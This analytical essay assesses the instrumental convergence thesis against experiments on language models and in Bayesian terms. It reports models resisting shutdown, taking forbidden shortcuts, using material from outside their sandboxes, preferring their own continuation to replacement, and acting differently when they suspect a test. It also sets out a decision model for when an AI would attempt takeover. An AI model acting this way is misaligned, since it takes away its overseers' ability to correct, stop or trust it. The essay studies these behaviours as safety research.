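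The pursuit claim fails if capable agents that could use a means, and would benefit from it, do not seek it. This is harder to test, because a defender can explain a null result by saying that one of those conditions was not met. If a model lets people switch it off halfway through its work, a defender can say that the model was too weak to realise that being switched off would stop it finishing the task, that its goal was one of the exceptions the thesis allows, that the disadvantages of resisting outweighed the benefits or, in Omohundro's terms, that something counteracted the drive.

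*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, reports a systematic review that found no clear case of full intentional power-seeking in current systems. It adds that this is probably because the systems are not yet sophisticated enough, not because the theory is wrong. That may be right, but unless someone states how sophisticated a system has to be, the same explanation could be given for every later model that also shows no such power-seeking.

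Each of these replies could be true, so the remedy is to check them as part of the experiment.

| Explanation of a null result | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|
| The model was too weak | Tell the model to use the means, and count only models that then manage it |
| The goal was an exception | Draw the goals at random from a published list |
| The means cost too much | Measure success with and without the means, and include a version in which using it is allowed |
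| Training had counteracted the drive | Test versions of the same model from before and after that training |
| The model suspected a test | Run versions that differ in how much they look like tests |

The researchers also have to decide what "likely" means. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut in one run out of five is not likely to do so in the ordinary sense. But if it had more than five options, it would still pass Gallow's test, because it would take the shortcut more often than if it picked at random.

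### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known experiments. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade gave models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Palisade then made the instructions progressively clearer. In the clearest version, it told the model that it must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

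A later and much larger version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Behaviour differed greatly between models and changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, since developers rely on the system prompt to limit what users can ask for.

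Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Palisade's setting. The investigators read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it explicitly that complying with shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

This is good evidence against a general survival drive in that model. It is much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because the coffee robot also stays on in order to finish its task. Palisade's later title attributes the behaviour to incomplete tasks. It remains open whether models resist only when a shutdown would interrupt an assigned task, or whether training has given them a tendency to stay on whatever the task. An experiment in which the shutdown always interrupts a task can't distinguish these possibilities,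 but one could announce the shutdown after the model has answered the last problem. A model that resists only to finish its task would then have no reason to resist.

A defender of the thesis can explain the effect of the clearer instruction by saying that it changed the model's goal from solving the problems to solving them unless told to stop, so the model pursued its goal in both cases. This is consistent, but predicting the behaviour then requires knowing how a model ranks conflicting instructions. That is an ordinary example of Turner's point that predictions require assumptions about how an AI selects plans.

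Thorstad asks how far results like Palisade's can support an argument about catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that future systems will do so, and that future systems will do so even when the result would be existential catastrophe. He thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The third claim is the furthest from the experiments, in which a model that resisted shutdown got to answer a few more simple problems. For a model to resist shutdown even when that would cause a disaster, it would have to be indifferent to the disaster, and Palisade's experiments did not test this because they involved no disaster.

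He and colleagues took a broader approach in 2025 with InstrumentalEval, a set of tests based on the classic lists of convergent drives. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applies it to versions of OLMo-3 saved at different points in training, which is one way to test whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes such behaviour more common. InstrumentalEval has six groups of tasks. A second model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.5 count as instrumentally convergent.

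The cut-off can exaggerate small changes. If training moved every response from 0.48 to 0.52, the reported rate would jump from 0 to 100 per cent. The study therefore also measures how often two judges give the same verdict, which shows whether the labels are stable. Two judges can still agree and both be wrong, for example by counting a model's remark about wanting to continue as an attempt to do so. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* takes the view that the safety concern remains, but that critics such as Gallow have changed what its defenders need to show.

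### Seven tasks with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to the kind of test the pursuit claim requires, because it varied how useful the means was. It gave ten models seven routine office computing tasks. In one, a cost-control system is about to end a training run that the model has to preserve. The official route is to save the work and request an extension, and the shortcut is to interfere with the cost-control system. In another, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the model can either cut back the team's services and request more credits or take credits from another team without approval.

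Each task came in eight versions. In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route was open. In other versions, somebody was watching, the rule was vague, or the stakes were higher, in one case with an existential framing as well. Two versions permitted the shortcut, though in one of them it didn't help. In the last version, the rules still forbade the shortcut, but the official route no longer led to success. Each model attempted every version of every task three times, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. A program checked the final state of the files and services to decide whether the model had used the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on a judge's reading of what the model wrote.

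The models used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 extra cases with 210 runs of each version. Telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

An instrumental explanation predicts this increase, since the shortcut matters most when nothing else works. But the total allows at most 86 cases across the baseline and the blocked version, so the blocked version had between 33 and 59, or 16 to 28 per cent of its runs. In at least 72 per cent of the runs where only the forbidden route could finish the task, the models did not take it. An agent that wanted only to finish would have taken it every time, as long as it understood the situation and was able to.

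A simple model of the choice shows why the results for stakes are puzzling. Let $g$ be how much the shortcut adds to the chance of success, $V$ the value of success to the agent and $k$ its aversion to breaking the rule. It should use the shortcut when

$$gV > k.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and $V$ is 1. With the official route open, the shortcut adds perhaps 0.2, and the agent obeys the rule. With the route blocked, it adds 1, and the agent breaks the rule. Tripling the value of success while the route stays open gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which also exceeds $k$, so the agent should break the rule then too. The experiment found that blocking the route had a clear effect, but it found nothing similar for raising the stakes. Perhaps a sentence in a prompt about critical stakes hardly changes how much a model values success. Or perhaps models don't weigh the gain against the rule at all, and some used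 the shortcut because they had run out of other things to try.

The two versions that permit the shortcut are the best check on whether models use it because it is useful, since it helps in only one of them. If models used it equally often in both, they would be using it for some other reason, such as its availability. Someone who believes the pursuit claim should be willing to predict a difference before seeing the data. These versions also give some indication of whether a model can use the shortcut, which helps to rule out inability as an explanation of the low rates elsewhere.

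Most of the cases came from a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models produced about 57 of the 86 cases, using the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, while the other eight models used it in about 2 per cent of theirs. Three of the seven tasks accounted for about 73 cases. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of agents and goals, but on this evidence a model's developer is a better predictor of whether it will use a shortcut than the shortcut's usefulness. The samples are small, so even a model with no cases in 168 runs could have a true rate of around 2 per cent. At that rate, an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day would often break a rule.

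Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes an action, not its cause. Some of their shortcuts are standard examples of convergent behaviour, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, while others are related conveniences included for comparison. They also built the usefulness of each shortcut into the task. Palisade in effect did the same, since a model that is off can't answer questions. Experiments like these can refute the pursuit claim for the models tested, but they can't refute the usefulness claim, because the designers chose situations in which it holds.

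### Power beyond what the task needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had models administer a realistic Linux system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and strategic concealment. Their estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. When the prompt explicitly told the models to seek power, their method detected it every time.

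That control shows that the models could do the things in question and that the test would have detected them. Azarm and Wei also corrected their estimates using cases labelled by people, which matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. In an invented example, an automatic judge catches 90 per cent of real cases but also flags 4 per cent of innocent runs. If it flags 6 per cent of all runs, the true rate is only (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3 per cent, and most of the flagged runs are false alarms.

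The control doesn't show that power would have been useful to the models. This matters because Azarm and Wei count behaviour as power-seeking when it goes beyond what the task requires, and an agent with a small task may soon stop acquiring things, like the one that stopped after six units of resources. If the usefulness claim is true, we should therefore expect a low rate of excessive acquisition on limited tasks. Such a rate is mainly evidence against the idea that models want power for its own sake or without limit.

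Azarm and Wei found that other failures, including resistance to having one's goals modified, were more pronounced than power-seeking. They list this resistance separately from power-seeking, but it is also one of Bostrom's convergent means. So the experiment gives a null result for some convergent means and something closer to a positive result for another. A defender of the thesis who had named goal preservation in advance as the strongest case could claim some support.

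### Equal temptation, unequal behaviour

The evidence that bears most directly on prediction comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. One Anthropic evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios, tested whether models would use material from outside a sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

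If the material was equally useful to all four models, its usefulness can't explain why one used it about thirteen times as often as another. Someone who knew only that it would help would have to make the same prediction for each model, and would be badly wrong about at least one. The difference came from the models, and presumably from how Anthropic had trained them.

Inability to use outside material is also an unlikely explanation for why Mythos 5.2 leaves it alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. In a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

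The assumption of equal usefulness could be wrong, however, because a more capable model may finish more of its tasks unaided and so gain less from outside help. If Mythos 5 could complete half the tasks without the outside material and Mythos 5.2 could complete 95 per cent, the material could add up to 50 percentage points to the older model's completion rate and at most 5 to the newer one's. An agent weighing that benefit against a small aversion would behave differently in the two cases. Rerunning every scenario without the outside material would show how much of the gap this difference in usefulness explains.

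Another Anthropic test suggests that this is only part of the explanation. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before releasing them. According to Faisal, the evaluation combines 26 sandboxes with various tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios, and never tells the model that it is allowed to leave the sandbox.

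Siren counts reaching outside separately from misaligned use, by which O'Rahilly and Kaviani mean use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The newest models still reached outside for help in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but they misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. The models differed in what they did after finding something useful, which is the step where, according to the pursuit claim, usefulness should determine what they do.

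The wording of the instructions influenced the models much more than pressure to complete the task. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Naming the sandbox and listing its rules made every model at least 68 per cent less likely to reach outside it. This suggests that the models were responding mainly to what they took to be allowed and much less to pressure, which agrees with the weak effect of stakes in the office tasks.

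Giving the model a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox also reduced how often it reached outside, by 7 to 33 points. Without the tool, a model that noticed a weakness had to exploit it or do without the outside material. Sharadin argues that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. That argument has a practical use here, because the designers reduced the behaviour by adding a better alternative, without making the outside material less useful. With all three measures in place, the models reached outside in 0 to 3.7 per cent of scenarios.

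A defender can reply that Anthropic had counteracted the drive, first through training and then through instructions, and that the rate of 39 per cent shows what happens when developers have not yet done so. This reply has some merit, because a person who had dismissed the thesis as empty would not have expected a model to use outside material in two scenarios out of five when nobody had told it to stay in its sandbox. But the reply limits the pursuit claim to models whose developers have taken no effective measures against the behaviour. The size of the fall shows that such measures can be effective, at least in scenarios like these. The reply would be more convincing if the defender said in advance how much training it should take to bring the rate down and how long the effect should last as models improve.

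### Self-preservation without a purpose

Even when a model protects itself, it may not be doing so as a means to another goal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has models choose between a deployed system and a candidate to replace it, with the model playing the deployed system in some trials and the candidate in others. Models playing the deployed system tended to prefer keeping themselves when the candidate was only slightly better. This preference weakened as the candidate's advantage grew, and some models came to accept replacement.

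Caution could explain part of this, because replacing a working system takes effort and can go wrong. If the candidate scores 60, the deployed system scores 58, and the effort and risk of switching are equivalent to losing 3 points, keeping the deployed system is the right choice. But that is true whichever role a model is given, and most models in the role of the candidate preferred themselves as soon as they had any advantage, so their choice on the same facts depended on their role.

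The paper describes instrumental convergence as "opportunistic", appearing mainly where the facts leave room for doubt, but this reading of the result is questionable. If a model's goal is for the job to be done well, a better successor serves that goal, and the model's own survival is not a useful means to it. A model that keeps its place anyway is either pursuing a goal its successor would not share or favouring itself for no further reason, as people often do. Only the first would be an instance of convergence, because in the second case self-preservation would be something like a final goal, or a habit of speech learned from human writing.

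The same problem is sharper in experiments at the University of California, where models protected one another. Fortune (2026) reports that this "peer preservation" was more common when a model knew that other models were present in the scenario. Keeping another model running does not obviously help a model with its own task. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing patterns in human data, where people protect their relatives and even strangers. Other explanations they suggest are a general aversion to harming other agents or something like solidarity.

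If imitated human instincts can lead a model to protect another model, they can presumably lead it to protect itself. A shutdown experiment alone would not distinguish such an instinct from an instrumental motive, but varying how useful survival is for the model's task would. An instrumental motive should disappear when the model has finished its task or when a successor would do it better, and should be strongest when nobody else can do it. An imitated instinct should be much less sensitive to these conditions. Equal resistance in all three conditions would refute the instrumental explanation of the models' behaviour, though the resistance might be just as dangerous.

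### Models that consider whether they are being tested

The low rates so far indicate how models behave elsewhere only if models behave the same way in experiments. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a reason to doubt that they do. It reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The same model had the lowest rate of using material from outside its sandbox.

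A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and believing it need not change what the model does. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for inspecting a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested is connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

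One can work out how much this could matter. Suppose, in the worst case, that a model which suspects a test never misbehaves, so that every case comes from runs in which it has no suspicion. If the observed rate is $r$ and the model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, its rate when it suspects nothing is

$$u=\frac{r}{1-a}.$$

The table applies this to an observed rate of 3.1 per cent. The shares of 43 and 96 per cent come from tests that measure different things, so the results illustrate the size of the problem and are not estimates for any model.

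| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Highest rate when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 96% | 77.5% |

If the model suspects a test 43 per cent of the time, the null result still largely holds. If it suspects one 96 per cent of the time, the result rules out very little, because a rate of 3.1 per cent is then compatible with a model that nearly always uses the outside material when it thinks nobody is checking. The gap between 39 per cent and 3.1 per cent could therefore reflect better values, greater suspicion or both.

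There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn gives awareness rates of 1 to 2 per cent for the older model Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. The worst case in the table therefore exaggerates a real effect.

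Awareness can also distort positive results. A model that takes a dramatic scenario for fiction may play the part the story seems to call for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept their tasks ordinary and their stakes low partly for this reason, and the resulting rate of 5.1 per cent is probably better evidence about everyday use than a rate from a scenario where somebody threatens to delete the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani, by contrast, designed Siren's scenarios to be tempting, so its figures describe how models behave under temptation, not how often they leave their sandboxes in normal work.

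A defender may also explain away a null result by saying that the model suspected a test, and that a capable agent would behave well while people were watching because being caught misbehaving would lead them to retrain it or switch it off. This follows from the usefulness claim and may be true of some models. But a model with no such motive would behave equally well, so the test can't distinguish them. Reading the model's reasoning, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini, could help, but AISI finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

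An experiment like Hobbhahn's could test why Mythos 5.2 behaves well, because it changes only the model's awareness of being tested. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its rate of using outside material should rise towards 39 per cent when researchers suppress the suspicion. If its training explains the behaviour, the rate should stay near 3 per cent. Researchers would have to confirm that the suppression did not also damage the model's ability to follow rules, for instance by checking that it still obeyed harmless ones.

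## What a near-certain premise adds to a forecast

Few people on either side doubt the usefulness claim, which the experiments on language models could not test. People who expect AI to cause a disaster usually put this claim near the start of their case, but probability theory limits how much a claim that nearly everyone already accepts can raise a forecast.

### The most it can add

Suppose a person gives probability $P(D)$ to an AI disaster and $P(U)$ to the usefulness claim. If they become certain of the usefulness claim, Bayes' rule gives their new forecast:

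$$P(D\mid U)=\frac{P(U\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(U)}\;\le\;\frac{P(D)}{P(U)}.$$

The inequality holds because $P(U\mid D)$, the probability of the usefulness claim given a disaster, can't be more than 1. Someone who was already 99 per cent sure of the claim and then learns it is true can therefore multiply their forecast by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the general point that learning something you already thought very likely calls for only a slight rescaling of your other probabilities.

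| How sure the person already was | Largest possible factor | A forecast of 10% becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.001 | 10.01% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 10.1% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 11.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 20% | 5 | 50% |

Even these figures are usually too high. A forecast reaches the limit only if the usefulness claim must be true for a disaster to happen. Even if the claim were false, a machine could do terrible harm because somebody ordered it to.

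The pursuit claim is much less certain, so learning whether it is true could change a forecast more. Suppose a person thinks the claim is 50 per cent likely, and puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent if it is true and 2 per cent if it is false. Their forecast is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 16 per cent. Learning that the claim is true would raise the forecast to 30 per cent, and learning that it is false would lower it to 2 per cent. Gallow reaches the same conclusion without numbers, writing that the claim about what an agent would rationally pursue is "the one doing the work" in arguments for doom.

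Experiments can only make the pursuit claim more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such cases with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A gambler knows that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. When she sees heavy clouds, she becomes more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy, and so more confident that Mudrunner will win. Jeffrey's rule keeps the horse's chances on a muddy course and on a dry one the same, but gives the muddy case more weight. If an experiment raises someone's confidence in the pursuit claim from 50 to 70 per cent, the same rule gives a forecast of 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 21.6 per cent.

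Some philosophers think the rule is too rigid, because what we learn can also change the figures it holds fixed, as can easily happen here. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, one model often used material from outside its sandbox, and later models did so far less. Someone might conclude that the pursuit claim is more likely than they had thought, but that the behaviour is also easier to correct. If they cut the chance of disaster given pursuit from 30 to 15 per cent, their forecast falls from 16 per cent to 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 11.1 per cent, even though they are now more confident in the pursuit claim.

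### Necessary but not news

A forecast may depend on a claim that can hardly raise it. Suppose the pursuit claim can be true only if the usefulness claim is, because capable agents don't seek things as means unless those things help. Suppose also that the figures above still hold and that the person is 99 per cent sure of the usefulness claim.

| What the person learns | Forecast of disaster |
|---|---|
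| Nothing yet | 16.0% |
| The usefulness claim is true | 16.1% |
| The usefulness claim is false | 2% |
| The pursuit claim is true | 30% |
| The pursuit claim is false | 2% |

Confirming the usefulness claim would raise the forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, but refuting it would lower the forecast by fourteen points. Similarly, an investigator who hears that a burnt house contained air learns nothing about why it burned, but proof that it contained none would overturn every theory of the fire. Critics who call the usefulness claim uninformative and defenders who call it essential can therefore both be right.

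*The Veto Variable* relies openly on a near-certain premise. It accepts that Gallow's randomly drawn desires produce only biases, and argues instead from something closer to logic, that if a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early reduces how much of the goal it achieves. Hardly anyone who understands this premise will dispute it. The remaining doubts are whether the machine has a goal that takes time, whether it counts being stopped as a loss, and what it would give up to prevent that.

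The usefulness claim plays the same part in the best-known argument for catastrophe. Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's version in six premises:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
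- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The usefulness claim is not on the list, but according to Thorstad, people use it to support the third and fourth premises, since it is hard to think of a useful goal for which power would be no help. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the conclusion a 26 per cent chance. If they already took the usefulness of power into account in choosing those figures, hearing about it again is no reason to raise them.

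People can easily count the claim more than once because it comes in many forms, such as the chess robot, the coffee robot, and a theorem about regions and resources. The forum writer who became slightly more worried on learning that somebody had proved the hypothesis reacted reasonably if the informal argument had left some doubt, but a second proof should have had almost no effect.

### People who had never thought of it

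All this assumes that the person already accepted the claim. Some people believe that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody builds it to want to survive, which is close to what LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019. The coffee robot example can change their minds without giving them any new facts about machines, because they only have to notice something that follows from what they already knew.

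Standard Bayesian theory has trouble with this because it assumes a rational person is already certain of every logical truth. Clark Glymour raised a related difficulty, which Garber tries to solve in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by pointing out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The oddity's probability was already 1, so by Bayes' rule it could not raise the probability of any theory, yet it raised Einstein's confidence in his.

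Garber answers that Einstein gained confidence from discovering, after devising his theory, that it implied the oddity. To allow for such discoveries, Garber drops the requirement that people be certain of all logical truths. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. His model treats "the theory implies the observation" as a single statement and ignores its inner structure. He requires only that someone who is certain of A and that A implies B also be certain of B. He then proves that people can obey this rule and still give nearly every statement of the form "A implies B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

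Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people consider whether having a goal gives a machine like the coffee robot a reason to stay on, whatever the goal is. Both think that if it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that advanced machines will often resist shutdown, and that if it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent. One of them thinks the idea is only 20 per cent likely to be true, so her forecast is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12 per cent. The other is 99 per cent sure of it, so his forecast is just under 40 per cent. If both come to fully accept the argument for the idea, her forecast rises by 28 points and his by less than half a point, and both reach 40 per cent.

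The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this account of logical learning. Bas van Fraassen objects that it lets people be unsure about logic while holding them to rules of probability that seem to require certainty about it. Another objection concerns a physics student who first hears of Einstein's theory and is told at the same time that it explains Mercury's orbit. She rightly becomes less confident in Newton's theory, but her probability for the logical fact can't have risen, because she never had a lower one.

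Many people are probably in the student's position about machines, because the question had never occurred to them. One proposal for such cases is to add the new possibility while keeping the ratios between those already considered. Suppose someone thought a machine was nine times as likely to accept shutdown as to resist it out of a built-in wish to survive, which gives a 10 per cent chance of resistance. They then realise that a machine might resist because it could not otherwise finish its task, and they give this twice the weight of the built-in wish. The ratios are now 9 to 1 to 2, and the chance of resistance is 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. The proposal doesn't settle how much weight the new possibility deserves. That depends on how often machines will plan for goals and how easily they could interfere with their switches, which are factual questions that the argument about the coffee robot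 leaves open.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and the results give some idea of how many people the thesis might still surprise. Of those experts, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though this is hard to square with the abstract, which says only 21 per cent had heard of it. 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent accepted something like the conclusion while knowing at most the name.

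The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. This is weak evidence that learning the thesis makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship.

The thesis remains a reason for people's forecasts even if they learned it long ago and it can no longer change those forecasts. Garber points out that Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for Einstein's theory, although it no longer raises anyone's confidence in it, because it would have raised their confidence if they hadn't already known about it. Likewise, the usefulness claim strongly supports the forecast in the table above, which is about eight times as high if the claim is true as if it is false.

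### Nothing from nothing

Once a forecast accounts for the thesis, only other claims can raise it much further. Thorstad and Gallow both argue that substantial conclusions need substantial assumptions. Thorstad makes this point under the heading "Nothing from nothing", in reply to the many authors who, he says, have taken the argument from power-seeking to need few assumptions about what AI agents are like or what motivates them. The assumptions he lists include how developers build the systems, how well the systems can learn values, and what environments they train in. Gallow asks for empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have, or whether they will have any.

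Thorstad illustrates the gap with the word "misaligned". A machine that attached slightly too much value to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because people don't want it to have that goal, but nobody expects it to overthrow humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on machines that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that value something else so highly that the amount they could get would outweigh that harm. Power would be useful to all these machines, including the first one, so its usefulness doesn't help us predict which kind developers will build.

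He also doubts that training will go wrong so badly. Researchers once trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect the keys for their own sake and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks examples like this depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research, as a machine does in one of Russell's scenarios. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

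A model's answer is evidence that it can recognise such a plan as wrong, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a real task and real tools. Mythos 5 could presumably have explained why people put AI agents in sandboxes, but in Anthropic's tests it often used material from outside its sandbox.

Thorstad also illustrates a point about shutdown with his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it once asked. A machine could likewise have a reason to stay on, as the thesis implies, and still shut down on request.

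Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that seems to rule this out. Under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. Designers might be able to build an agent that does care, and some natural replies to Thornley deny this condition.

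If staying on would lead to a global catastrophe, it would defeat many of the goals it usually serves. For example, a machine whose goal is to sell coffee needs customers. As Thorstad says, predicting that machines would resist being shut down even then takes strong premises about how little they care for people. These premises don't follow from the claim that staying on is usually useful.

Tarsney derived predictions about what an agent would risk for power while assuming nothing about which outcomes it prefers, so "nothing from nothing" is slightly too strong. But he still needed assumptions about how the agent chooses and how much control it would gain.

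### One term among several

Carlsmith has since offered a way to organise the missing assumptions. He asks when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world, and starts with what the AI must be like. It must make plans and act on them, consider takeover as one of those plans, and care about results in the world over a long enough period. For example, a machine that has to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month to complete.

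If all this holds, the AI's choice depends on five quantities. Let $B$ be the value to it of the best plan that doesn't involve takeover, $W$ the value of the world it would control if it won, $k$ its aversion to what it would have to do on the way, $L$ the value of trying and losing, and $q$ its chance of winning. Treating the choice as one of expected value, as Carlsmith roughly does, the AI tries to take over when

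$$q\,(W-k)+(1-q)\,L>B.$$

This is Tarsney's gamble for absolute power, except that it adds an aversion and failure need not be the worst outcome. If the usefulness claim applies to this AI, $W$ is larger than $B$. $W$ is 1 throughout the table, so the claim holds in every row.

| Best plan without takeover ($B$) | Aversion ($k$) | Value of losing ($L$) | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
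| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | More than 90% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | More than 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | More than about 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

Carlsmith uses the framework to show how much the classic argument depends on assuming that some AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If the AI is almost certain to win, what it thinks about losing hardly matters. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out. Then even a tiny advantage of $W$ over $B$ is enough, and the usefulness claim nearly settles whether the AI would try to take over. Without that assumption, much more depends on the other terms. For example, conquering the world to be surer of having made a single paperclip looks like a much worse plan if there is a 1 per cent chance that people would respond by destroying the paperclip.

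The value of winning also depends on what would be left to rule. Someone who would enjoy being given a peaceful kingdom might not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it.

### What testing can't rule out

Tarsney argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, it is at least hard to be very confident, before releasing a new agent, that training has removed the tendency. His reasons are the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of checking an agent's values before it has a real opportunity to act on them. He also needs the premise that a superhuman agent that wanted power would be a catastrophic risk, but he does not need takeover to be likely.

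Invented figures show how these parts combine. Suppose half of all new agents would seek power by default, and training removes the tendency in nine out of ten of them. That leaves 5 per cent of all agents with the tendency. If a test before release catches 80 per cent of those and never raises a false alarm, an agent that passes has about a 1 per cent chance (0.01/0.96) of seeking power. If the test catches only 10 per cent, because agents can often tell that they are being tested, the chance is about 4.5 per cent.

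A 1 per cent probability would not justify predicting disaster, though it might justify not releasing the agent. But the calculation assumes that half of all agents seek power by default, a number that comes from the pursuit claim. If it had assumed 5 per cent instead, the final figure with the better test would have been about 0.1 per cent. Tarsney is unsure that alignment will be hard, and cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built on language models are easier to align than those trained by reinforcement learning.

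Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the other side. He notes that fear of existential risk from AI has led to an international summit, a Californian bill and a gift of more than $600 million to a single organisation, and he thinks concern on that scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. He also thinks the methods researchers have proposed to make agents accept shutdown would considerably reduce the agents' performance. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1 per cent might reasonably refuse that loss, while someone who puts it at 4.5 per cent might readily accept it.
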